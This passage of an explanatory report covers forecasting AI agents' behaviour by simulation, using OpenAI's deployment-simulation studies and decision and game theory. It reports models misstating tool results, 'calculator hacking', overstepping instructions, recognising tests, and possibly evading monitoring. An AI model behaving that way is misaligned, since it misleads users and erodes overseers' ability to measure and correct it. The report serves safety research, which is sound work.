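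Even a perfect score on the index would show only a statistical match, because D1 to D4 compare overall rates. The 451 people were also paid volunteers playing a part, and a customer who has really lost a flight would probably differ from the simulators even more.

A simulated buyer might tell the purchasing agent about the price cap, the March deadline and a preferred brand in its first message. In the real episode, the buyer mentions the deadline only after 30 steps, when the agent has already spent time on a rival supplier that can't deliver before May. In the simulation, the agent never contacts that supplier, so it never learns the supplier's price.

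### Why training can tolerate invented replies

People who build simulators for training can fairly argue that the simulated replies don't have to match any real system. Li and colleagues trained an agent on 1,000 successful episodes from their simulator. On the science tasks, it did as well as an agent trained on 1,000 real episodes, and an agent trained on both sets did better than either. A purchasing agent could likewise use any reasonable set of prices to learn to compare quotes before accepting an offer. Prices that vary between practice episodes may even work better for this than one company's real prices.

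This defence works when the simulator gets the rules right and invents only the facts. But an agent trained with the instructed model in Long and colleagues' household test might learn to rely on a command that doesn't exist. Liu and colleagues similarly point out that an agent could earn a reward for work it hasn't done if the simulator gives the right reply but records the wrong state.

Predicting a single episode is different, because the facts of that episode matter as much as the rules. In the earlier example, one search in three turns up a good rival quote, which lowers the agent's chance of accepting the supplier's offer from 90% to 30%. Suppose the supplier has an ideal simulator, which invents a good quote in exactly one episode out of three. Its simulated agents will accept 70% of the time, the correct rate for manufacturers of this kind.

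This manufacturer has the $41.50 quote, so the real chance of acceptance is 30%. The supplier will predict "accept" and be wrong 70% of the time. Running more simulations or training the simulator better would not correct this.

Giving the simulator real facts helps, as the WebShop result suggests. The supplier can give its simulator the offer it made, the emails it sent and any prices that rivals publish. An insider can give a simulator much more. OpenAI, for example, has a tool simulator with access to company records. If the supplier learned about the $41.50 quote and added it to the simulated database, the simulated acceptance rate would fall from 70% to about 30%, even if the simulator still invented the stock figures and the credit report.

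## Rerunning deployed agents from company records

OpenAI built its tool simulator for deployment simulation, a method that continues real conversations with a model the company hasn't released yet. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), all at OpenAI, describe the method in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They ran simulations with more and with less information, and could check many of the forecasts against what happened after a release.

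### The method for chat conversations

The simplest version covers ordinary ChatGPT conversations. To forecast how GPT-5.4 would behave, the researchers picked random user messages from recent traffic with GPT-5.2. They deleted everything after the chosen message in each conversation and had GPT-5.4 write the next reply to what remained (the prefix). Another model, the grader, checked each reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content or false claims about what a tool had returned. After GPT-5.4's release, the same grader checked a sample of its real replies.

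In the paper's notation, r(X → Y) is the rate of one kind of misbehaviour when model X continues conversations that people had with model Y, and r(X) is the rate once X is deployed. The method uses r(5.4 → 5.2) as its forecast of r(5.4).

This is resampling limited to a single reply. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns brought no meaningful improvement.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, all from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It left out temporary chats, business accounts and conversations with attached files, so the results may not hold for those. Software removed identifying details from each conversation. OpenAI warned in the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety report for a later model, that this step may cause the grader to flag facts as fabricated when they are not.

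### How close the forecasts came

Williams and colleagues measure the error of a forecast with

error = max(predicted rate / observed rate, observed rate / predicted rate)

An error of 1 means a perfect forecast, and an error of 2 means the forecast was double or half the real rate. The median error across the GPT-5 series was 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), which announced the method. The table shows some of the results for GPT-5.4, in incidents per 100,000 replies.

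| Misbehaviour | Observed, GPT-5.2 | Predicted, GPT-5.4 | Observed, GPT-5.4 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.04 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.7 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 |

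The method did best in the first row, where the rate tripled and the forecast came within 5% of the new rate. The largest error for GPT-5.4 is in the last row, on calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser tool to do arithmetic but behaves as though it had run a search. The forecast implied a fall of about 85% from GPT-5.2's rate, but the real rate more than tripled. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the current method.

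A forecaster could also have assumed that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2. The researchers preregistered the hypothesis that their simulation would beat this forecast, but the results did not support it (p = 0.66). The simulation had a lower log-loss in 11 of the 20 categories, but not on average. The median error for GPT-5.4, calculated from the published rates, is about 1.5 for both methods.

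The simulation had a smaller error than a forecast of no change in 8 of the 11 categories whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. Developers most need to foresee large changes, but nobody knows before a release which categories will change. Selecting those categories afterwards also biases the comparison against the no-change forecast.

The other comparison was with Challenging Prompts, an OpenAI test made up of prompts that caused past misbehaviour. It covers only disallowed content. Over three releases, 13 rates of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes (92%), and Challenging Prompts 7 (54%). Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts concerned extremism, where no model failed the test, so its results showed no direction of change.

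The announcement calls the forecasts "pre-registered," which simplifies their timing. The researchers registered a first set on March 6, 2026, before the release of GPT-5.4. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered a second set on April 20, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The table shows the second set.

With the first set, the advantage over Challenging Prompts was not statistically significant (p = 0.13). With the second set, it was significant (p = 0.006). The researchers then found two mistakes in their comparison figures, and correcting them raised p to 0.047. Both corrections counted against their own method, and they reported all three versions. They warn against treating the final figure as confirmation, because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes.

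### Where the errors came from

A forecast can go wrong because people bring different conversations to the new model, or because the simulated environment differs from the real service. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 continue conversations that people had held with GPT-5.4 itself. The ratio of the predicted rate to the real one then splits into two factors:

r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4 → 5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4)]

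The first factor on the right is the effect of the changed prompts, and the second is the effect of the simulated environment. If one is above 1 and the other is below 1, they partly cancel.

The largest errors came mostly from the environment. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The error for calculator hacking was a factor of 21, so the environment must account for a factor of at least 21/2.5, or about 8.

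The researchers suspect that the main cause was a difference between their software and the software that produces ChatGPT's real replies, which they say they have since fixed. Although OpenAI had the weights, logs and tools, its simulation of its own service was still badly wrong in one category. A supplier renting the same model from another company would be in a much worse position.

OpenAI repeated the environment check for the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), this time with GPT-5.5 and only for disallowed content. The median error was 1.2, and most of the differences were small enough to be due to chance. But the simulation had changed too much for OpenAI to fairly score the forecasts it had published for GPT-5.5 in April, so as of that report, the GPT-5.4 forecasts were the only blinded ones with a published score.

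For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI compared two simulated rates, r(5.6 → 5.5) and r(5.5 → 5.5), instead of a simulated rate with a real one, so any bias that affects both simulations equally cancels out. From this comparison, OpenAI predicted that disallowed sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies and harmful mental-health replies would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%, with no other statistically significant changes. A manufacturer could use the same approach to test whether a new model would accept more offers than the old one, even if it didn't trust either simulated rate.

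Prompts also affect misbehaviour rates, even when the model stays the same. For the typical category, rates varied more from week to week under one model than they changed from one model to the next. Williams and colleagues conclude that the latest conversations are probably the best starting points, but note that OpenAI also changed its instructions to the models during these periods, which may explain some of the variation.

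### New and rare misbehaviour

The grader can only count kinds of misbehaviour that someone has already described. A separate automated audit therefore searches the simulated replies for new ones. When the researchers later ran the audit on a simulation of the GPT-5.1 release, it found calculator hacking, which first appeared with that model. This is encouraging, but it is only one case, and the behaviour was fairly common.

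Rare failures are harder to find. OpenAI doesn't expect its simulations to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a sample of 1 million has only about a 10% chance of including even one. To find a rare but disastrous action, an auditor would need to use prompts designed to provoke it.

### Simulating coding agents

The agent study used about 120,000 recorded Codex episodes in which OpenAI employees had worked with GPT-5.4. The researchers kept each episode up to the last user message and had GPT-5.5 carry out the final turn. A separate copy of GPT-5.4 simulated the tools, because letting an unreleased model change files and contact other services on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to forecast.

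The simulator had four aids. The last column of the table applies them to the supplier from the running example.

| Aid | How the simulator used it | Could the supplier get the equivalent? |
|---|---|---|
| The original run | It gave identical calls their recorded replies, adapted replies for similar calls, and reproduced failures such as a service outage | No, and nobody has it before the episode takes place |
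| The code as it stood at the time, including files not yet saved to the project's history | It ran commands on a copy and returned the real output | No, since this would be a saved copy of the manufacturer's database |
| Past tool calls and replies from other conversations | It looked up what a given tool's replies are like | Only from its own purchasing software |
| Read-only access to network services | It checked what a call would probably have returned | Only for public websites |

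To measure realism, the researchers gave a discriminator, also based on GPT-5.4, the shared history and two versions of the final turn, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. It picked the simulated version in 11.6% of cases without the aids and in 49.5% with all four, where guessing would give 50%. Each aid the researchers tested seemed to help on its own, and the benefits added up.

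Two months earlier, OpenAI had reported a similar test in the GPT-5.5 card, in which the simulator had the original run and the code. The discriminator picked the real version 52.5% of the time. Access to the original run and the code may therefore provide most of the benefit, although the two tests may have differed in other ways.

Only insiders have these aids, so the rise from 11.6% to 49.5% is good evidence that access to the agent's surroundings makes a simulation more realistic, but much weaker evidence that anyone could predict what an agent will do.

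### Looking real and being right

The simulation had to cover only the final turn. Every earlier message and tool result was real, so errors could not build up before that point. If a buyer had interrupted the purchasing agent after step 30, an equivalent test would have simulated steps 31 to 60 and used the real record for the rest.

The simulator had access to the original agent's run of that turn. When GPT-5.5 made a call that GPT-5.4 had also made, the simulator could copy the recorded reply. Williams and colleagues note that the original run helps less when the new model takes a substantially different path. If GPT-5.5 searched for 5,000 valves instead of 10,000, for example, the simulator would have to rely on its other aids.

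The discriminator was a language model from the same family as the simulator. Over eight rounds, the researchers had agents improve the instructions for both, alternately making the simulator more convincing and the discriminator better at telling simulated from real. The result is therefore more impressive than fooling an untrained judge. Still, a score near 50% shows only that this discriminator couldn't tell the difference, and an engineer who knew the project might notice a reply that makes no sense.

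A simulated run can pass even a perfect discriminator without matching the real run. Two real runs of the agent that accepts 70% of offers at random would reach different decisions 42% of the time, yet the discriminator would pick each as the real one equally often. In OpenAI's test, the two versions also came from different models, so the agents may often have acted differently while both looked authentic.

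This matters less for OpenAI's purpose, which is to estimate rates of misaligned behaviour, meaning actions that go against what the user or developer wants. When GPT-5.4 repeated the final turns it had originally carried out, the simulated rates were close to the real ones. The announcement describes them as "just about, within error bars". This is direct evidence of a statistical match, and it comes from an insider that had all four aids.

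GPT-5.5 appeared more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in most categories. It more often treated existing work as its own, ignored limits on what code it could change, or acted when the user had only asked a question. Nearly all of this behavior was minor. On a severity scale from 0 to 4, about one final turn in 10,000 reached level 3 with either model, and none reached level 4.

OpenAI ran the simulation again for GPT-5.6 Sol, which overstepped its instructions far more often than GPT-5.5. The news site Transformer, in *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, notes that the highest rate in OpenAI's chart was 0.00251, or about a quarter of a percent of real coding tasks from OpenAI employees. At that rate, 120,000 tasks would include about 300 cases.

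### Whether models took the simulation for a test

A simulation can also fail because the agent recognises it and behaves differently. Williams and colleagues tested this with GPT-5.2 on real ChatGPT conversations, simulated ones in which GPT-5.2 generated a new last reply, and conventional tests. They had separate copies of GPT-5.2 read each record and classify it as real use or a test. They also searched the model's reasoning for remarks about being tested for alignment or about oversight, such as how someone would grade the answer.

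| Measure | Real conversations | Simulated conversations | Conventional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% in alignment tests, 0% in others |
| Reasoning about oversight | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76.0% |

Real and simulated conversations were about equally likely to look like tests. Many of the real conversations classified as tests came from people trying out the model or asking for help with school assignments. The second row shows the largest relative difference, but it is based on only about 54 real and 21 simulated cases, out of roughly 300,000 conversations of each kind.

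This supports the earlier assumption that an agent can't distinguish the simulation from reality, but only for chats in which everything before the last reply was real. The model usually recognised conventional tests by obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. The supplier's simulation starts from a purchasing task that the supplier wrote, so it is closer to these tests than to OpenAI's simulated conversations.

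### An outsider's version with public data

Outside auditors don't have OpenAI's conversations, so Williams and colleagues tried a public substitute, WildChat. It contains about a million conversations that people had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024 in return for free access. The researchers had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each regenerate the last reply in 100,000 of these conversations, then compared the results with the real rates for that model.

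Simulations that started from WildChat, which contains two-year-old conversations with much weaker models, had an average error of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those that started from recent OpenAI conversations. The WildChat simulations correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, where chance would give 50%. WildChat therefore gave a useful rough estimate, though clearly a worse one than the company's own data.

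A further test withheld the model's reasoning from the grader. OpenAI's graders normally read the full reasoning when they look for misaligned behaviour, but an outsider would have only the visible reply. For these categories, the average error with WildChat was 2.5 when the grader had the reasoning and 3.1 when it didn't. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.115), but with so few categories the test could easily miss a real effect.

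Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, repeated the comparison with two more models and got errors of 3.6 and 4.0. The error rose little in most categories but roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty, which makes sense because a confident answer shows no sign of the doubts that came before it.

This test hid the reasoning only from the grader. The model being simulated still reasoned normally before its reply. The results are therefore weak evidence about the earlier problem of continuing an agent's episode without the reasoning from its previous steps.

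Public chats are also a poor guide to agents. About two thirds of the sampled WildChat conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% were only a single greeting. Sheahan and Carroll identified six kinds of misbehaviour as most relevant to agents, such as misstating tool results or claiming to have finished a task. Errors for these were about 37 times as large as for the others. Calculator hacking is one of the six, but WildChat still revealed it in GPT-5.1 at close to the real rate.

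Ranking models by misalignment may be easier than estimating how often each one is misaligned. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 judge whether each reply was misaligned in any way. For the 11 models that also appeared in published results from Petri, an Anthropic auditing tool that invents high-stakes scenarios, the two rankings were almost identical (rank correlation 0.97). This is surprising because Petri's scenarios are so unlike everyday chats. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both methods may mostly measure common faults, such as making things up, and they can't rule out that an OpenAI judge favours OpenAI's models.

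### What outsiders can check

Almost all of this evidence comes from OpenAI, which ran the simulations, wrote the graders' instructions and holds the conversations. The Decoder's article on the method, *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*, reports the results and limitations but includes no independent test. Other researchers could repeat the WildChat simulation with OpenAI's public models, but without real rates to compare it with, they could not tell whether the error was 2.44 or much larger.

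Using the same grader for the forecast and the real replies can also hide misbehavior that the grader misses in both. Suppose a model misbehaves in 100 of every 100,000 replies, in simulation and in real use, and the grader detects only 20 in each. The forecast would look perfect, although both figures are a fifth of the true rate. Several of OpenAI's categories depend on the model's reasoning to reveal what it is doing, and OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol.

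In its assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) likewise warns that if future models appear to misbehave much less, they may only have become better at evading monitoring. METR argues that outside evaluators cannot settle this with ordinary pre-release tests, because they would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

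## What an outside predictor can still get right, and what decision theory asks of it

OpenAI's simulations forecast rates over thousands of conversations, whereas the predictor in Newcomb's problem has to forecast one person's choice. But the predictor can be wrong surprisingly often and still create the conflict between decision theories that the problem is famous for.

### How accurate the predictor has to be

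Let R be the chance that the predictor is right, and assume it is the same for people who take only the opaque box and people who take both. Evidential decision theory values each choice by the money a person can expect, given that choice:

one box: R × 1,000,000
both boxes: (1 − R) × 1,000,000 + 1,000

Taking one box has the higher expected value when 2R > 1.001, or R > 0.5005. Neal uses this threshold to argue that a Newcomb problem doesn't need a near-perfect predictor. At R = 0.51, the predictor is barely better than a coin toss, but the expected value is $510,000 for taking one box and $491,000 for taking both.

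R makes no difference under causal decision theory, because the choice can't change what is already in the opaque box, and taking both boxes adds $1,000 however good the predictor is.

Sjölander expresses the difference in two formulas. An evidential agent picks the act a with the highest E(U | A = a), its estimate of the average payoff among people who choose a. A causal agent picks the act with the highest E(U(a)), its estimate of the average payoff if an outside intervention made everyone choose a. Such an intervention would change the choices but not what is in the boxes.

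The threshold depends on the payoffs, and would be 55% if the opaque box could hold only ten times as much as the transparent one. Nozick presumed that everyone would take both boxes if the predictor were right 60% of the time. Neal thinks he was wrong. Many later discussions assume an accuracy of 90%.

Overall accuracy can mislead, though. Let a be the predictor's accuracy for people who take one box and b her accuracy for people who take both. Repeating the calculation with separate accuracies, evidential decision theory favours one box when

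a + b − 1 > 0.001

The left side is how much more often she forecasts "one box" for people who take one box than for people who take both. If 70% of people take one box and she forecasts "one box" for everyone, she is right 70% of the time, well above 50.05%. But a is 1 and b is 0, so the left side is zero. Every opaque box is full, and an evidential agent who knows this takes both boxes.

The supplier in the purchasing example was in this position when it forecast "accept" for every manufacturer. A predictor's forecasts have to differ between agents that will choose differently, but they don't have to reproduce an episode's tokens or actions.

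### Forecasts based on groups

Neal describes how someone could predict choices in Newcomb's problem with no special technology. The participants come from a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, who differ in religion, diet, reading and much else, perhaps including how they approach the problem. The predictor has data on earlier participants and can tell the groups apart using records such as church membership lists or library records. She might reach 80% accuracy without modelling anyone's thoughts.

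This works as a Newcomb problem only if the participants know little about her method. Neal discusses a story by Viger, Hefer and Viger in which an oracle asks a contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. She is, and she knows that such students nearly always take both boxes, so she can infer before choosing that the opaque box is empty. Her choice then gives her no further evidence about the box, so evidential decision theory, like causal decision theory, recommends taking both.

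In the town, a participant can't make that inference, and the two theories disagree. Neal sides with the causal theory. He argues that anyone who learnt exactly how her background had influenced both her choice and the forecast would take both boxes, so she should take both without learning it. The philosopher Arif Ahmed rejects this step. Her choice is evidence about the box only until she learns the link, so on his view she faces two different problems before and after learning it, and can rationally answer them differently.

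### Functional decision theory and the predictor's input

Functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares proposed as an alternative to both theories, treats a choice as the output of a function. In simplified notation, it picks the act a with the highest

E(U | do(f(x) = a))

Here f is the chooser's decision function, x is its input, and "do" means supposing that f gives the output a on the input x wherever anyone computes it. If the predictor filled the boxes by computing f(x), then supposing that f(x) is "one box" also means supposing that the opaque box is full. The theory therefore recommends taking only the opaque box, even though the choice does not affect the past.

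By the same reasoning, a predictor who only consults church membership lists has not computed f, so the chooser should take both boxes. An exception would be a town whose residents all reason as the chooser does, because their past choices would then be outputs of the same function.

A predictor may also compute the right function on a different input, x′, like a calculator given a different sum. Some differences don't matter, such as the order of the numbers being added. But if x contains the rival's quote of $41.50 and x′ doesn't, the agent can reject the offer on x and accept it on x′ without inconsistency. Its output on x doesn't determine its output on x′, so the agent has no reason to think its decision affects the forecast.

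A chooser who is unsure which input the predictor had can still compare the expected payoffs. Let s be the chance that the predictor computed f on the real input, or on one that f treats the same way, and suppose that otherwise her forecast is unrelated to f(x). Taking only the opaque box then adds s × $1,000,000 to its expected contents and gives up $1,000, so it is better when s is above 0.1%. The supplier has no chance of having the manufacturer's whole context, so in that case s is the chance that f treats the supplier's input the same way as the real one.

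### When the chooser might be the simulation

Neal thinks near-perfect prediction requires simulating the participant's thoughts. The simulation would have to include the room as well as the participant, because a choice might depend on whether a particular memory surfaces or a pencil lead breaks in the middle of a calculation.

If a detailed simulation of a person is conscious, as he assumes, then the participant can't tell whether she is the real one. Causal decision theory may then recommend taking one box. If she is the simulation, taking one box causes the real participant to receive $1,000,000. If she is real, taking one box costs her $1,000. If both possibilities are equally likely, the expected gain is $500,000 and the expected loss is $500.

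The argument works only if the simulation looks the same from inside as the real situation. A participant who notices something that the predictor could not have known or made up can conclude that she is real, and under causal decision theory she should then take both boxes. The $41.50 quote alone would not show the purchasing agent that it is in the real episode, because a tool simulator might have invented it. A quote that the agent could confirm by phoning the rival would be better evidence.

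*Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) gives two examples of how the difficulty of simulating an agent convincingly depends on the task. In the first, two donors each submit a program that decides how much to give to a charity, up to $100,000, and a trusted third party runs both programs in simulation before running them for real. The programs receive only a list of numbers, so they cannot tell the simulation from the real run. In the second, the agents have to send the money from their owners' online bank accounts, so the third party would need a convincing replica of the bank, including everything an agent could look up there. Kovarik and colleagues find it plausible that the difficulty rises sharply with how much the agent interacts with the real world.

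### What past behaviour reveals about new situations

A supplier that can't see an agent's context may still have watched the agent in earlier negotiations. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) prove limits on what an observer can infer from an agent's past behaviour about its decisions in a new setting.

They assume that the agent acts as if it had a causal model of the world and picks the decision with the highest expected payoff under that model. They also assume the model is "grounded", meaning it gives the correct probabilities for what follows each decision in the original setting. The observer sees the agent's inputs, decisions and payoffs in enough detail to know the results of every possible decision, but can't see the model. An agent is weakly predictable in a new setting if the observer can rule out at least one decision, and strongly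 predictable if the observer can rule out all but one.

Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. In the original setting, 40% of patients have a certain blood pressure reading. Treatment A works for all of these patients, and treatment B works for half. Among the other 60%, each treatment works for a third. Now the AI has to treat patients who also take a second drug, which gives all of them that reading.

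Nothing changes for the 40% who would have had the reading anyway. They contribute 0.4 to the success rate of treatment A and 0.2 to that of treatment B. But the record doesn't show how the other 60% would respond once the drug has changed their reading. The AI might believe that treatment A would then help none of them and treatment B all of them, which makes A's success rate minus B's 0.4 − (0.2 + 0.6) = −0.4. Or it might believe the reverse, which makes the difference (0.4 + 0.6) − 0.2 = 0.8. Both beliefs fit everything the AI has done, so the observer can't rule out either treatment.

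In this simple case, the first theorem amounts to the following test. The observer can rule out treatment B if

P_A(success, z) − P_B(success, z) − (1 − P(z)) > 0

Here z is the reading that the drug imposes, P(z) is the share of patients who originally had that reading, and the first two terms are the shares of patients who had it and recovered under each treatment. If treatment A still worked for everyone with the reading and treatment B for half, the result would be positive once more than two thirds of the original patients had the reading. Past behaviour is therefore more informative about a new situation the more common that situation already was.

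Other theorems show that watching an agent in several settings narrows the range of its possible preferences. If nobody knows how the setting has changed, only that some part of it has, the observer can't rule out any decision, however long the record. Knowing how common each input is in the new setting can help, but it doesn't in the example when the AI moves to older patients, 90% of whom have the reading.

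Some beliefs stay hidden even in the original setting. The observer can estimate bounds on how much harm the agent thinks its decisions cause, but learns almost nothing about whether the agent considers them fair, meaning that a patient from another group would have done equally well.

Bellot and colleagues also relax their assumptions. If the AI's model may be wrong by up to 0.1 on a standard measure of distance between distributions, the lowest possible advantage of treatment A falls from −0.4 to −0.55. Knowing how the causes are connected can raise this lower bound again.

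These are worst-case results. They allow the AI to believe that a treatment would help nobody in a group for which it previously worked a third of the time. A forecaster who assumes that agents have more ordinary beliefs can predict much more, but the forecast depends on that assumption. Unlike the observer in the theorems, the supplier can rent the manufacturer's model and test how it responds to situations that have never occurred. But the supplier sees only about 2% of the agent's inputs, while the observer sees all of them.

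### Predicting success rates without running the agent

Fujikawa, Tamura and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Behavior Maps*, predicted how well models would do as agents without letting them act. They took 500 recorded episodes of ALFWorld's household tasks, produced by two models, and measured the probability that each of 100 openly available models assigned to each recorded action. They then subtracted each model's average, which left a profile of 10,388 numbers, one per step, showing which actions are relatively likely for that model in each situation.

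Models with similar profiles are neighbours on the "map". The researchers predicted a model's success rate from the known rates of its neighbours. The table shows how well these predictions correlated with the real rates, compared with predictions based on parameter count.

| Tasks | Prediction from model size | Prediction from neighbours on the map |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 0.63 | 0.88 |
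| TextWorld (text adventures) | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| BFCL (function calls) | 0.48 | 0.69 |
| MiniWoB++ (web pages) | 0.64 | 0.28 |

The typical error on new household tasks was 9 percentage points. On web pages, the map did worse than model size, although using the profiles differently raised the correlation there to 0.56. For the average over all four sets of tasks, combining the profiles with model size gave a correlation of 0.83, versus 0.74 for model size alone.

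Models close together on the map also tended to take similar actions in a similar order, even when they came from different developers. In a separate test with eight models, the researchers measured the relative entropy between the models' real trajectories and compared it with distance on the map. Both measures put the 28 pairs of models in nearly the same order (rank correlation 0.95), but the map overestimated the relative entropy by a median factor of 7.5. The map can therefore be used to find which models act alike, but not to measure how different two models are.

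A model's overall success rate doesn't show what it will decide in a particular case, and the map did not clearly help to predict which tasks a model would complete. Models of the same family or size were about as similar in their pattern of successes as neighbours on the map, or more similar.

The agents in the 100-model experiment also had very little hidden state. Each saw the first observation and its last four steps, and acted without planning or writing out its reasoning. Fujikawa and colleagues did study planning, reasoning, retrieval and summaries, with 12 models on customer-service tasks. Adding two of these features had an effect close to the sum of their separate effects, so someone who knows which features an agent's program has could estimate its profile without testing every combination. They would still need the probability that the model gives to a fixed text, which many commercial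 services don't provide.

### Paying to simulate another player

The predictor discussed so far has no stake in the outcome, but a supplier does. In their 2023 study of games with simulation, Kovařík and colleagues ask when a player should give up some payoff to simulate the other player, and how the other player should respond.

In their main example, Alice has $100,000 in savings and can entrust it to an AI from a company called Bobble. If the AI cooperates, it makes a profit of $50,000, which the two split equally. If it defects, Bobble takes all $150,000. Alice can also pay $7,000 to simulate the AI and learn what it will do, then trust it only if it will cooperate. The table gives the payoffs in thousands of dollars, with Alice's first.

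| Alice's choice | The AI cooperates | The AI defects |
|---|---|---|
| Trust without simulating | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| Walk out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Simulate, then decide | 18, 25 | −7, 0 |

Without the last row, Alice walks out because she expects Bobble to cheat. With it, the game has a second equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither side gains by departing alone. Let d be the chance that Bobble has made the AI defect. Alice is willing to mix blind trust and simulation when they are worth the same to her:

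25(1 − d) − 100d = 25(1 − d) − 7

This gives d = 7%. Let t be the chance that Alice trusts blindly. Bobble is willing to mix when cheating pays the same as cooperating, which means 150t = 25, so t = 1/6. Alice therefore simulates five times out of six. Compared with walking out, she gains $16,250 on average and Bobble gains $25,000.

If the cost of simulation fell to $2,000, Alice would still simulate five times out of six, because that share depends only on Bobble's payoffs. Bobble would cheat less, 2% of the time instead of 7%.

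Simulation can also hurt both sides. Kovařík and colleagues describe two partners who could start a profitable business and keep the proceeds in an account that one of them protects with a four-letter password. If the other could easily simulate the choice of password, she would steal the money, so her partner would refuse to start the business. In a zero-sum game, however, where one side's gain is the other's loss, the ability to simulate can only help the simulator.

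These results assume that the simulation is perfectly reliable and captures every part of the other agent. The researchers also warn that a company could hand over false source code or change the code afterwards.

### When the simulated player can toss a coin

In *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024) change one assumption so that the simulator learns the probability of each action but not which action the agent will take.

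Alice can now lend $100,000 to Bob, whose robot acts for him. If the robot cooperates, each side gains $20,000, and if it defects, Bob keeps her $100,000. Simulation costs $2,000. If Alice could learn the robot's exact action, an equilibrium with simulation would exist as before. But suppose that Bob submits a robot that cooperates 99% of the time. Alice won't walk out over a 1% risk, so Bob can lower the figure further. Her expected gain from trusting a robot that cooperates with probability p is

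20p − 100(1 − p)

This reaches zero at p = 100/120, or 83.3%. Once she has paid for the simulation, she would trust a robot that cooperates exactly that often, so Bob has no reason to offer a better one. But then she never earns back the $2,000, so she doesn't simulate, and in the only remaining equilibrium she walks out.

The 2024 study proves more generally that this kind of simulation can't create an equilibrium that is better for both players if the robot sees the other player's move before acting and never picks a response that is worse for one player without being better for the other.

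It can help when Alice is able to trust Bob partially, without the robot being able to tell. Suppose that partial trust gives each side $10,000 if the robot cooperates, and costs Alice $25,000 if it defects. She prefers full trust when

20p − 100(1 − p) ≥ 10p − 25(1 − p)

which means when p is at least 75/85, or 88.2%. Bob does better under full trust, so he now has a reason to stop there. At that level Alice expects $5,900 from full trust, more than the simulation costs. In the resulting equilibrium, Bob mostly submits this robot but submits one that always defects 8% of the time, and Alice still makes about $3,400 on average.

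Sometimes everyone is better off if the predictor learns only the probabilities. For example, a simulation can show that a partner will pick a password at random without revealing the password, so their business can go ahead.

### Whether hidden state works like a private coin

To an outsider, an action that depends on an unseen note looks much like one that depends on chance. Suppose that one in six of Bob's robots has a note in its memory that makes it defect. If Alice knows this but can't tell which robot she will meet, then simulating a large sample of them shows 83.3% cooperation, and she is no better off than if each robot defected at random with a probability of one in six.

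Her position is worse if she can simulate only a robot with an empty memory. With a coin, she at least learns the true probability. Here the simulation shows 100% cooperation, so she trusts every robot. If half the robots had the note, she would lose $40,000 on average, plus the cost of the simulation. The studies of memory and compaction described earlier suggest that this could happen without any intent to deceive, since an agent may lose its instructions or pick up bad habits as it works.

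However, a note exists before the robot acts, so Bob can disclose it. If he gives Alice the robot's actual memory, she can run the simulation with it and learn what that particular robot will do. This restores the first kind of simulation, in which both sides can profit and Bob cheats only 2% of the time. Bob can't disclose a coin toss that hasn't happened yet, but he could fix the robot's random draws in advance and give Alice the seed. The draws would then be more recorded state, and the earlier evidence on busy servers suggests that a seed alone often isn't enough.

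Keeping a log helps even when it is disclosed too late for a forecast. If Bob has to keep the robot's full log, Alice can check afterwards whether the robot defected because of an instruction or a chance event. That may deter Bob from planting an instruction.

Some hidden state can't be disclosed in advance. A tool result that arrives at step 40 does not exist when the simulator makes a forecast at step 10. Until step 40, the result is more like a random event than a hidden fact, though the simulator may be able to query the same tool.

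Disclosure also depends on trust, because Bob could hand over a false memory or edit the real one later. He may have honest reasons to refuse as well, such as protecting other customers' data in the same files.

### Coarse forecasts or exact copies

Neal's town supports the view that coarse prediction is enough. Evidential and causal decision theory disagree even when the predictor is only 51% accurate, so a predictor using ordinary statistics can create a Newcomb problem. For many practical purposes, a forecaster doesn't need to predict single decisions. For example, the forecasts of misbehaviour rates from company and public data were useful without matching any one conversation.

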